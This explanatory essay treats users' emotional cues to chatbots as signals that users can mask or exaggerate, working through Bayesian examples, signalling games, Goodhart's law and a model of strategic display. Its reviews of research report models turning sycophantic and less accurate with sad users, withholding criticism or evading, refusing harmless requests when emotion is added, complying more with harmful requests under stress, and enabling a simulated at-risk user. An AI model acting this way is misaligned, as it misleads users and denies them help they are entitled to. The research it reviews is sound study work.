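# How emotional cues lose their meaning when users learn that they change a chatbot's answers

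## Emotional cues as evidence about a user's state

People usually reveal something about how they feel when they write or speak to a chatbot. An *emotional cue* is anything in a user's message or voice that a system can read as a sign of that feeling, such as capital letters, a sentence that breaks off, a tremor, or the words "I'm scared". Chatbots pick up these cues, and their answers can change in response. Some of these changes are deliberate, since a developer may want a frightened person to get a gentler reply, while others emerge from training without anyone writing a rule. Once users know that sounding upset changes the answer, they can choose how upset to sound, which makes the cue weaker evidence of what they feel. Economists analyse such situations as signalling games, and many people know the general pattern as Goodhart's law.

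A patient with advanced cancer who wants to know her odds of survival might send a chatbot either of two messages. In one, she writes in a panic that she can't sleep or breathe, and begs to know whether she is going to die and what her chances are. In the other, she states the type and stage of her cancer without emotion and asks for the five-year survival rate. If both messages contain the same medical facts, should the answers differ, and would the difference still serve its purpose once patients knew about it?

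Patients do ask such questions. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* reports that they increasingly get cancer information from chatbots, and that badly framed survival figures can cause false reassurance or excessive fear. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) showed that language models can estimate a patient's survival accurately in some settings, though the accuracy varied with the type of cancer and the institution. Many patients also want comfort. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who used chatbots while seeking care, more than half of the daily entries mentioned emotional support. A developer who wants a chatbot to provide both facts and comfort therefore has a reason to pay attention to a patient's emotional cues.

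### From the feeling to the reply

Information can be lost at each step between the patient's fear and the chatbot's answer. Her *felt state* is what she feels, the *displayed cue* is what appears in her message, and the *detected cue* is how the system interprets it. A frightened woman may write flatly because she always writes that way, and a detector may mistake gallows humour for despair.

Medical researchers use "cue" more narrowly. The coding scheme in *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations* uses it only for hints, such as vague wording or a remark about poor sleep, and uses "concern" for an unpleasant emotion the patient states outright. Here "emotional cue" covers both, because users can fake either one and a chatbot can react to it.

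*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own emotions with the predictions of models, most of which were trained on outside observers' labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement in unscripted monologues was close to 0 for activation (how calm or excited the speaker felt) and around 0.3 for valence (how negative or positive). For the best model, agreement on valence rose to 0.8 on the passages that mattered most to the speaker personally.

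Few subjects matter more to the patient than her own survival, so a system has a fair chance of recognising that she feels bad. But much of the difference between a panicked message and a flat one is in activation, which the models identified little better than chance. The figures apply only roughly to typed chat, because the data were recordings and transcripts of speech and a language model judged how much each passage mattered to the speaker.

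*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well readers detect the emotions that people express, which may differ from what they feel. In the study, 123 social media users labelled the emotions expressed in 729 of their own posts, and then strangers and five language models labelled the same posts. Agreement with the users' labels ranged from none to fair, depending on the emotion, with scores of 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses. On a separate accuracy score with a maximum of 1, the language models averaged 0.40. Human readers averaged 0.32 when they shared the user's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they did not. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but no reader can detect a feeling that the user kept out of the post.

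A rule that ties a chatbot's answers to a user's distress can fail even when the chatbot detects the distress. In one test conversation in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a simulated widow had stopped taking her blood pressure medication and no longer wanted to fight her illness. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated her distress as moderate and identified an intention to die. The test software then added this assessment to the model's instructions, but the model still produced a reply that the researchers classed as enabling.

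### What the policy changes

A *distress-conditioned policy* is a rule, written or learned in training, that makes what a chatbot discloses depend on the distress it detects. The least intrusive version changes only the tone, so the patient gets the same survival figure, expressed with more sympathy. A policy can also change the timing or order, for example by having the chatbot ask whether she wants numbers before giving any, or discuss treatment first. It can also change the content by omitting or misstating the figure. A change of timing delays the answer, but a change of content can leave her with no answer or a false one. The *stakes*, meaning how much a user gains or loses from the difference between the answers, are therefore usually highest when the content changes.

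Two chatbot replies can both be sympathetic in tone but differ in content. *Communicating With Children With Cancer* gives an example in which a parent asked about a son with stage 4 osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Microsoft Copilot expressed sympathy, gave a five-year survival rate of around 27%, and explained why the individual case might differ. A chatbot that the researchers had built to support parents was also sympathetic, but it gave no number and advised trusting the medical team and concentrating on the child's comfort. The parent's emotion was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the chatbots. A single chatbot that chose between these replies based on how upset the parent sounded would have a distress-conditioned policy on content.

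The categories are easy to confuse. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a test item about an upbeat 63-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer whose new scans show rapid progression. The model must choose between withholding some details to maintain hope and disclosing everything immediately. The second option specifies both what to disclose and when, so neither option fits a reply that offers the whole truth but first asks how much the patient wants to hear.

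Withholding information is not clearly wrong, either. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* reports that 25% of 522 patients surveyed preferred not to know even a general estimate of their life expectancy, and 31% preferred not to know their risk of dying within a year. Some of the patients interviewed for *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer* limited what they heard to protect themselves, while another wanted to know the chances of success before agreeing to more chemotherapy. A considerate adviser would want to know how much a patient wants to hear. Distress is only a proxy for that, because a patient may be terrified and still want every number, or be calm and want none.

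### The message as a move in a game

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard model. In a *signalling game*, a sender with private information chooses a signal, and a receiver without that information observes the signal and chooses an action. In the patient's case, the private information is her state, the signal is her message and the action is the reply. In Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, an employer cannot observe a worker's ability but can observe the worker's education and set the wage accordingly.

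In an *equilibrium* of such a game, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs match what senders do. In a *separating equilibrium*, users in different states send different messages, so the receiver can tell which state a user is in. In a *pooling equilibrium*, they all send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Many outcomes fall between these two.

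Which of these outcomes occurs in the patient's case depends on what patients want. Suppose the chatbot answers panicked messages softly and without figures, and flat messages with the figures. If distressed patients prefer the soft answer and calm patients prefer the figures, publishing the rule would change nothing, because everybody can still write as they feel. If all patients want the figures, the distressed ones gain by writing flatly, so all patients send flat messages (pooling). The chatbot may still treat panic as a sign of distress, since it never receives a panicked message that could test this belief. (Sobel's employer similarly takes any unexpected signal as a sign of the least skilled worker.) If all patients want the soft answer, calm patients also write panicked messages for as long as the chatbot answers them softly. Knowing the rule therefore makes emotional cues less informative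 only when some users prefer the answer meant for others.

A chatbot only partly fits the role of Sobel's receiver, who picks the best action given the signal. It follows a policy fixed by its training and instructions until somebody changes them. It is often more accurate to treat the developer, who occasionally revises that policy, as the receiver.

To tell whether a user has altered an emotional display, we need to know what they would otherwise have displayed. A user's *natural expression* is the emotion they would display if doing so didn't affect the chatbot's answer. This adapts the idea of a *natural action* from *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which is the action a person would take if they weren't concerned about what it signaled. *Masking* is displaying less distress than one's natural expression, and *exaggeration* is displaying more. Both are defined relative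 to how the user would naturally write, whatever they feel, so a frightened patient who always writes drily is not masking, and a contented one who is fond of exclamation marks is not exaggerating. *Muddled Information* also uses the concept of *gaming ability*, which here means how easily a particular user can change the emotion they display.

Researchers on animal communication make a related distinction between cues and signals. *The Indexical Voice* defines a cue as information that an animal gives off incidentally and a signal as information that it actively conveys. Cues can evolve into signals when displaying or exaggerating them benefits the animal. This takes generations of selection in primates, but a chatbot user can turn a cue into a signal from one message to the next.

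### What a cue is worth in numbers

The *informativeness* of a cue is how much it should change a rational observer's estimate of the user's state. This follows a definition that Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao adopt from the philosopher Brian Skyrms in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2017). Under that definition, a signal carries information about a state when the probability of that state given the signal differs from its probability without it. A cue can therefore be informative even if nobody makes good use of it.

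In an invented example, 1,000 users ask about survival odds, and 200 of them are distressed. All 1,000 write naturally. The system detects the cue in 160 of the distressed users (80%) and 80 of the others (10%). Of the 240 users who show the cue, 160 are distressed, or 67%. Of the 760 who do not, 40 are distressed, or 5%. Detecting the cue therefore raises the estimated probability of distress from 20% to 67%, and not detecting it lowers the estimate to 5%.

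A single number captures the strength of the cue. The *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which distressed users show the cue divided by the rate at which the others do, here 80% / 10% = 8. It acts on the odds:

odds of distress after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of distress before the cue are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 8 gives 2 to 1, which is the same 67%. The ratio for the absence of the cue is 20% / 90%, or about 0.22, which lowers the estimate to 5%. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. Skyrms's own measure is the binary logarithm of the probability after the signal divided by the probability before it. For distress that is log₂(0.67 / 0.20), or about 1.7, and it is 0 for a signal that changes nothing.

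Now let some users respond to the policy while the detector stays as it is.

| What users do | Distressed users with the cue | Other users with the cue | Distressed share, cue present | Distressed share, cue absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes naturally | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% | 8 |
| 80 distressed users mask | 80 | 80 | 50% | 14% | 4 |
| 80 other users exaggerate | 160 | 160 | 50% | 6% | 4 |
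| Masking brings both rates to 10% | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Exaggeration brings both rates to 80% | 160 | 640 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

In the last two rows, the cue is useless as evidence of distress. When both groups show it at the same rate, whatever that rate is, users with the cue are just as likely to be distressed as users overall, so the estimate returns to the initial 20%. The users' feelings have not changed, and 200 of them are still distressed.

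The middle rows are perhaps closer to what a developer would see early on. If eighty people change their behaviour, whether by exaggerating or by masking, the estimated chance that a panicked message comes from someone in distress falls from 67% to 50%. Exaggeration barely affects the estimate for a flat message, because the people who leave the flat group were calm anyway. Masking moves distressed people into that group and raises their number there from 40 to 120. Masking is therefore the greater concern for a developer who worries chiefly about overlooking someone in distress.

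### Goodhart's law

The collapse in the last two rows is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control something (quoted in Frankel and Kartik's 2019 paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*). The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from Goodhart through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular.

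In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls the origin of Goodhart's law. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped estimate the demand for money in Britain and found that it had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank credit, since interest rates seemed sufficient to control the money supply. The controls were removed in 1971, and within a couple of years broad money had grown far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the equation that broke down worst was nearly always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money. He turned this observation into the law, which he calls a "jocular footnote", at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia.

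Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote, not a proven result, and economists disputed even the original case. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, while Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to banks competing for deposits in new ways after the rules changed. His explanation resembles the chatbot problem. The developer studies conversations from a time when nobody knew of any rule, finds that 67% of the users who show the cue are distressed, and bases a policy on that figure. The policy then gives users a reason to write differently. Goodhart also noted that the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, held up through the same years. By analogy, an emotional cue that no policy uses may remain useful as evidence even after a cue that a policy uses has stopped being useful.

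*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the measure differs from the goal. In the extremal form, the relationship between them changes at extreme values. In the causal form, acting on one does not change the other. In the adversarial form, people game the measure. Masking and exaggerating emotion belong to this last form, although "adversarial" is a harsh word for a patient who writes calmly because she wants to be told her own prognosis.

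### Erosion and ordinary error

Even when everyone writes naturally, the system in the example misclassifies 120 of the 1,000 users. It misses 40 who are distressed and flags 80 who are not. These are ordinary detection errors. *Erosion* is the further loss that occurs when users choose to change how they write.

Ordinary errors can be large. *Psychiatric morbidity and its recognition by doctors in patients with cancer* (Fallowfield, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2001) compared 143 British doctors' ratings of distress in 2,297 cancer patients, made after a consultation, with a questionnaire that the patients had filled in beforehand. The doctors identified 29% of the patients whom the questionnaire flagged as distressed and correctly passed over 85% of the rest. In the group of 1,000, those rates mean that a doctor's judgement that someone is distressed raises the estimate only from 20% to about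 32%. Asking directly helps somewhat. On the Distress Thermometer, patients rate their own distress from 0 to 10. A meta-analysis cited in *Acceptability of the Distress Thermometer and Problem List* found that it identifies 77% of distressed cancer patients and correctly clears 66% of the others, which would raise the estimate to about 36%. Neither result comes from a chatbot, but the example's rates of 80% and 10% look generous in comparison.

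A better detector reduces ordinary errors but does much less about erosion, because even a detector that read displayed emotion perfectly would classify performed panic as panic. Higher stakes make erosion worse. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik show that as the incentive to take a higher action grows, the action reveals more about people's ability to game the system and less about what they would have done without the incentive. Past some point, a panicked message would be better evidence that the patient knows the rule than that she is afraid.

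The two kinds of loss also show up in different data. If a developer tests the detector on old conversations, written before anybody knew the rule, its score will stay the same even as the cue becomes less reliable in use. Field data mix the two losses. Some of the patients in the British clinics may have hidden their distress from the doctor on purpose, in which case the 29% includes some masking as well as oversight. To separate the two, a researcher has to keep the detector fixed and vary what users know, for instance by comparing people who have learned the rule with similar people who have not, and by checking each group's messages against a measure of distress that doesn't affect the chatbot's answers.

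## How expressed emotion changes chatbot answers today

The patient asking about her survival odds has a reason to hide or exaggerate her panic only if it changes what the chatbot tells her. Developers' published rules for their chatbots mostly let a user's distress affect the tone of an answer but not its content. In experiments, emotion often changed the content too, in ways those rules discourage.

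### What the published rules allow

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values. Two of them, honesty and care, can conflict when a user is upset. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. If a patient is frightened, care might seem to call for leaving something out of the answer.

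The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that comes closest to settling such a case. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also warns against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". A model may point out something the user has overlooked, for example before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A chatbot would go against this passage if it left out the patient's odds because it inferred from her panic that she would rather not know them. It could still ask her what she wants to know.

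OpenAI is also wary of answers that vary with what a model knows about the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) reports its principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. In OpenAI's example, a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision. The same reasoning seems to apply to a user who once sounded desperate. But OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance on the grounds that the style of a reply should suit the individual user.

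Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives similar guidance in its constitution, the document that describes the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In one example, a user says that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. The emotional cue may add to the reply, but Claude still helps with the code.

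*Claude's constitution* sets a stricter standard of honesty than everyday politeness does. According to the wording reproduced in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and deliberately vague answers meant to placate people breach honesty. With a grieving user, however, Claude may choose "which things to emphasize and how to frame them compassionately" while avoiding deception.

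Emphasis falls somewhere between tone and content. A reply to the patient could be entirely true but spend four paragraphs on treatment and half a sentence on survival, and she might learn less from it than a calm patient would from a plain answer. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict the content further. Anthropic gives "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested" as an example of an instruction that Claude should simply follow, because it has a plausible reason and little potential for harm. The instruction applies to every user, but a person who writes about their fear is more likely to be affected by it.

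### Sending distressed users to another model

OpenAI also has an openly stated policy of handling distress differently. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would begin sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and the company expected them to handle these conversations better.

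A month later, OpenAI also changed the default model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts and meant to help the model recognise signs of distress, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI reports that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour.

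Both measures are distress-conditioned policies that OpenAI adopted deliberately, and neither necessarily withholds information. The effect of routing on an answer depends on how the two models differ, and a slower model might give the patient a more careful account of her prognosis than the one she chose. But routing gives users who prefer the model they selected a reason to sound calm. The 65 to 80% figure measures how well replies met OpenAI's standards for sensitive conversations. It doesn't show whether a distressed user who asked a factual question got the same facts as a calm one.

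A published rule also describes only how a company intends its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

### Warmth, sadness and wrong answers

Developers often train chatbots to sound friendly, which can make them react to emotion in ways that no rule calls for. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies more warmly without changing their meaning or accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations (Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama) and put the same questions to the original models and the warm ones.

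All the questions had answers that the researchers could check. The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from original error rates of 4% to 35% depending on the task.

The researchers tested whether emotion mattered by adding a first-person statement to each question. Expressing sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 points, while expressing deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.24 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

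The additional 4.5 points measure how much more sadness harmed the warm models than the originals, not how much it would harm a chatbot that nobody had trained to be warm. This is a smaller limitation than it might seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic both aim for warmth in their chatbots, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

The warm models were also more prone to *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model consoles them and agrees. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users also expressed emotion, the gap widened only slightly, to 12.1 points on average.

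Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also reduced accuracy, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

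The researchers caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that real messages may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotional cue and a factual question. The patient's panicked message combines all three.

### Criticism withheld from unhappy users

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved badly or whether their opinions are sound. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so a softened reply is harder to detect. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, addressed this by giving each model the same text twice, first as somebody else's account and then as a message from the user. If the model criticised the stranger but not the user, it had withheld a criticism.

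The texts were 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even without information about the user's mood, the models withheld many of their criticisms of the user's conduct, from 27.7% for Claude to 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers then added a note to the model's instructions describing how the user had been feeling. On average across models, notes mentioning loneliness raised the share of withheld criticisms by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini had the largest increases, from 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion.

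One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury to convict. When the juror was presented as a stranger, the model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, it replied that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the juror was a user who had been feeling sad, it replied that some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

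Most of the increase in leniency also occurred when the stated mood was joy, so faking distress instead of stating joy would gain a user only about 2.5 points. The gain would be the full 10.3 points for a user who would otherwise have mentioned no feeling.

The type of emotion mattered more for opinions. When a model had partly agreed with a stranger's post, a positive mood in the user made it more likely to agree fully or to take no position. A negative mood mostly made it more likely to take no position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. The largest increases were in how often GPT-4o dropped an outright disagreement and took no position, which rose by 57.9 percentage points when the user was distressed and 63.2 when the user was angry. But GPT-4o had disagreed outright with fewer than a tenth of the posts, so these figures are based on only about 40 posts.

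Users who sound distressed therefore get less criticism from chatbots, but not much more agreement. This suits someone who wants to avoid being told off, but not someone who wants an honest opinion on a plan.

The effect also depends on how the model is told about the user's mood. A note in the instructions resembles what a chatbot might store about a user from earlier conversations, so a display of distress could still affect answers days later. In another version of the experiment, the user described their feelings in an earlier message. The overall pattern was similar, but Claude, which had reacted little to the note, withheld 16 points more criticism when the user reported distress. This second version is more relevant to the signalling problem because users control what they write more directly than what a system stores about them.

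### When emotion improves the answer

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) questions the claim that warmth makes models less reliable, and some of its results on users' emotions show the opposite.

Shi and colleagues first retrained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the source that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. One version of the data had warm replies and another kept the original replies. Even training on the original replies lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 14 points on mathematics problems, 9 on truthfulness and 16 on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Training on the warm replies was no worse overall. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from training on long chats and then testing on short, precise questions.

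This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of conversations and lost little or no accuracy. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations, which may have caused more forgetting, but neither experiment tests that explanation. The dispute chiefly concerns the 7.43 points that Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to warmth. It matters less for the extra effect of sadness, which appeared when the same trained models answered the same questions with a statement of sadness added.

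The second part of the study looks at users' emotions directly. The researchers made eight emotional versions of each of 1,664 test questions by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after it, for a total of 13,312. They gave these to Llama-3.1-8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, each in its original form and in two retrained forms.

In all six cases, emotion improved the score on the test of self-contradiction under pressure by 5 to 24 points. It also made the models less sycophantic, though usually by no more than 3 points. The original Llama remained extremely sycophantic, giving the independent answer only about 8% of the time.

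Emotion reduced sycophancy in Shi and colleagues' study but increased it in Li and colleagues' study, plausibly because the tests took different forms. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy questions made the model choose between fixed answers, so it could not evade them. Li and colleagues let the models write freely, and evasion was the most common change they saw on matters of opinion.

The medical results fit that explanation. On questions that called for a written answer, emotion lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. The original Llama fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. On multiple-choice medical questions, the same model scored 4 points higher with emotion. The patient's question about her prognosis calls for a written answer, so the drop in accuracy on written answers is more worrying for her. But DeepSeek's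 original model lost only 6 points on the written questions, and one of its retrained versions gained 3.

The position of the emotional remark also mattered. In one retrained version of Llama, placing it after the question raised the self-contradiction score by 36.8 points, compared with 12.0 points when it came before. Placing it after the question also lowered the mathematics score by 6.9 points, compared with 3.1 points when it came before. Two patients who express the same fear and ask the same question might therefore get different answers depending on whether they mention the fear before or after the question.

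### Refusals of harmless requests

An upset user may get a crisis-line referral or an outright refusal instead of an answer. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often emotion leads to refusal by adding a first-person emotional statement before harmless requests that were otherwise unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 17.19% to 21.35%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 6.25% to 22.91%. Some replies to the emotional requests offered sympathy without doing the task.

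These refusal rates are presumably higher than most users would see, because the researchers drew the requests from safety benchmarks, some of which collect harmless questions that sound dangerous. The test also included only about 128 harmless requests, so the increase on Llama comes from just a handful of them. The increase on Qwen is too large to dismiss as a result of the small sample.

Emotional statements did not consistently change how the two models handled harmful requests. But in *FreakOut-LLM* (2026), which Miao and colleagues cite, Kuznetsov and colleagues showed that stressful framing can make models more willing to comply with such requests. If both findings hold, the same cue could prevent an honest user from getting an answer and help a malicious user get one.

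### Tone and intensity

A user can also change the tone of a message without mentioning a feeling. In a 2025 study that Li and colleagues summarise, Gozzi and Fallucchi varied the emotional tone of prompts on reasoning tests and found small but consistent differences, with joyful prompts producing better results than fearful ones. Sun and colleagues (2026), whom Miao and colleagues cite, traced such effects inside the models, where they found patterns of activity that correspond to how pleasant and how arousing an emotion is. They linked these patterns to changes in refusal.

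The evidence is mixed on whether stronger displays of emotion have stronger effects. Li and colleagues chose loneliness as a low-arousal emotion and distress as a high-arousal one, and loneliness had the larger effect on withheld criticism. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, desperation had the strongest effects on Llama, both good and bad. It produced the largest gains on the self-contradiction test in all three versions and the largest losses in written medical answers in two of them.

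These comparisons are between different emotions, or between an emotion and none. They don't vary the intensity of a single emotion, for example from uneasy to worried to terrified. They therefore measure *responsiveness*, meaning how strongly the answer changes with the detected cue, mainly as the difference between showing an emotion and not showing it. This gives users little guidance on exactly how upset to sound.

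Developers can change how a model reacts through its instructions. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, its trivia score was the highest of any instruction they tried. This suggests that a chatbot can adapt its tone to a user's distress without getting the facts wrong. But the trivia questions contained no emotion, so the test doesn't show whether the model would still keep warmth and facts separate when answering a panicked message.

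### Which displays pay

Whether showing distress helps a user depends on what they want from the answer. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend and wants reassurance does better by mentioning their distress, because the chatbot is then less likely to tell them they were wrong. A patient who wants to know her survival odds may do better by leaving her distress out, because expressed emotion sometimes led models to refuse, evade or make more mistakes. Warm models also gave more false answers when users expressed sadness, which helps nobody, and users who don't know the right answer can't easily notice these errors.

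Most of the average effects are modest. If distress raises the rate of withheld criticism by about 10 percentage points, roughly nine users in ten would get the same verdict whether they mentioned their distress or not. A researcher comparing hundreds of paired messages can see this pattern, but a user in a single conversation could easily miss it. Some of the larger effects, such as Llama's 14-point fall in medical accuracy and Qwen's near-quadrupling of refusals, come from models with about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Commercial models also showed large effects. Gemini withheld criticism 17 to 25 points more often, and GPT-4o dropped most of its few outright disagreements. But the commercial models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the evidence shows more clearly that many model families react to emotion than how strongly current chatbots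 do.

Whether an effect was intended matters more to developers than to users. A user who has learned that sounding upset softens the verdict can exploit this whether or not OpenAI planned it. OpenAI chose routing, so it can explain, adjust or drop it. Evasive replies and wrong facts conflict with what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want. Removing them would take away a reason to fake or hide distress, and the developers would lose nothing they value. But a developer first has to discover these side effects, and a standard accuracy test without emotional messages will not reveal them.

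## Exaggeration: when displayed distress gets a preferred answer

The smallest thing a user can gain by sounding more upset is a gentler tone, which most chatbots will also adopt if asked. A more favourable judgement is harder to ask for, because praise is less reassuring when you have requested it, but the models that Li and colleagues tested criticised users less when the users seemed distressed. The largest gain is an exception to a rule. For example, a shop's chatbot might accept late returns only from customers who sound desperate, or a general chatbot might answer a frantic user's question but refuse the same question from a calm user.

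When everyone in the example of 1,000 users wrote naturally, 160 of the 200 distressed users and 80 of the 800 calm ones showed the cue. Suppose 160 more calm users learn that a panicked message gets the answer they prefer and start writing that way. Now 400 users show the cue and 160 of them are distressed, so the chance that a panicked message comes from a distressed user falls from 67% to 40%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.7, because 30% of calm users now show the cue instead of 10%. Flat messages remain almost as informative, since 7% of the users who send them are now distressed instead of 5%. A developer who only counted panicked messages would see them rise by two thirds and might wrongly conclude that users had become much more distressed.

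The figure of 160 is arbitrary. How many people exaggerate, and by how much, depends on what they gain and lose by doing so.

### How much exaggeration pays

Frankel and Kartik use a simple model of this choice, which they apply to credit scores and search rankings. For a chatbot, let η (eta) be a user's natural expression, measured as a number, and let x be the distress the user actually displays. The reply is also a number, which here stands for how soft it is:

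reply = βx + β₀

The responsiveness β is how much softer the reply gets with each extra unit of displayed distress. The constant β₀ is the part of the reply that does not depend on the display.

Displaying something other than one's natural expression costs the user (x − η)²/γ, where γ (gamma) is the user's gaming ability. The cost can include effort, discomfort at pretending and the risk of overdoing it. Because it grows with the square of the exaggeration, a slight exaggeration is almost free, and one twice as large costs four times as much. Users with a high γ pay less for the same performance. If s is the stakes, meaning how much the user values each extra unit of softness, then

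user's payoff = s(βx + β₀) − (x − η)²/γ

One more unit of displayed distress gains the user sβ and costs an additional 2(x − η)/γ. The user does best to keep exaggerating until the two are equal, which happens when

x = η + (s/2)βγ = η + mβγ

where m is half the stakes. The constant β₀ has dropped out, because users receive it whatever they display. The amount of exaggeration is mβγ, so it grows with the stakes, with the chatbot's responsiveness and with the user's skill. It does not depend on how distressed the user is.

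For example, one user might be quite upset but a poor actor (η = 6, γ = 1), while another is only mildly upset but a good actor (η = 3, γ = 4). With m = 1, they display distress of 6 and 3 if the chatbot ignores distress (β = 0), and 6.5 and 5 if β is 0.5. If β is 1, they both display 7, so the chatbot can't tell from their messages which of them is more upset.

The difficulty arises because users differ in their skill at exaggerating, not from exaggeration itself. If both users had a γ of 2, they would display 8 and 5 when β is 1, and anyone who knew the rule could subtract 2 from each. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, proves this in a more general model where an observer sees several features of each person. When everyone can distort a feature equally easily, the observer can subtract the distortion and recover the original values. When abilities differ, the observer cannot tell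 a person with a high natural level and little skill from one with a lower level and more skill.

Frankel and Kartik call this "muddled information". In Spence's example of education as a signal, able workers find education easier, so it separates them from less able workers. A convincing display of panic is not necessarily easier for people who are panicking. The good actor's γ might reflect fluency, experience with chatbots or a lack of scruples, and the chatbot can't infer how she feels from any of these.

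### What face value costs

Suppose η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is still 1. The variance of the display x is then 1 + β², where natural expression contributes 1 and gaming ability contributes β². The display therefore explains a share 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in natural expression.

The accuracy of the replies is a separate matter. If the developer wants the softness of each reply to match the user's natural expression, the error is βx + β₀ − η. Substituting the user's best display gives

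error = β²γ − (1 − β)η + β₀

and, if β₀ is set so that the errors average zero, Frankel and Kartik's formula for the mean squared error becomes

mean squared error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

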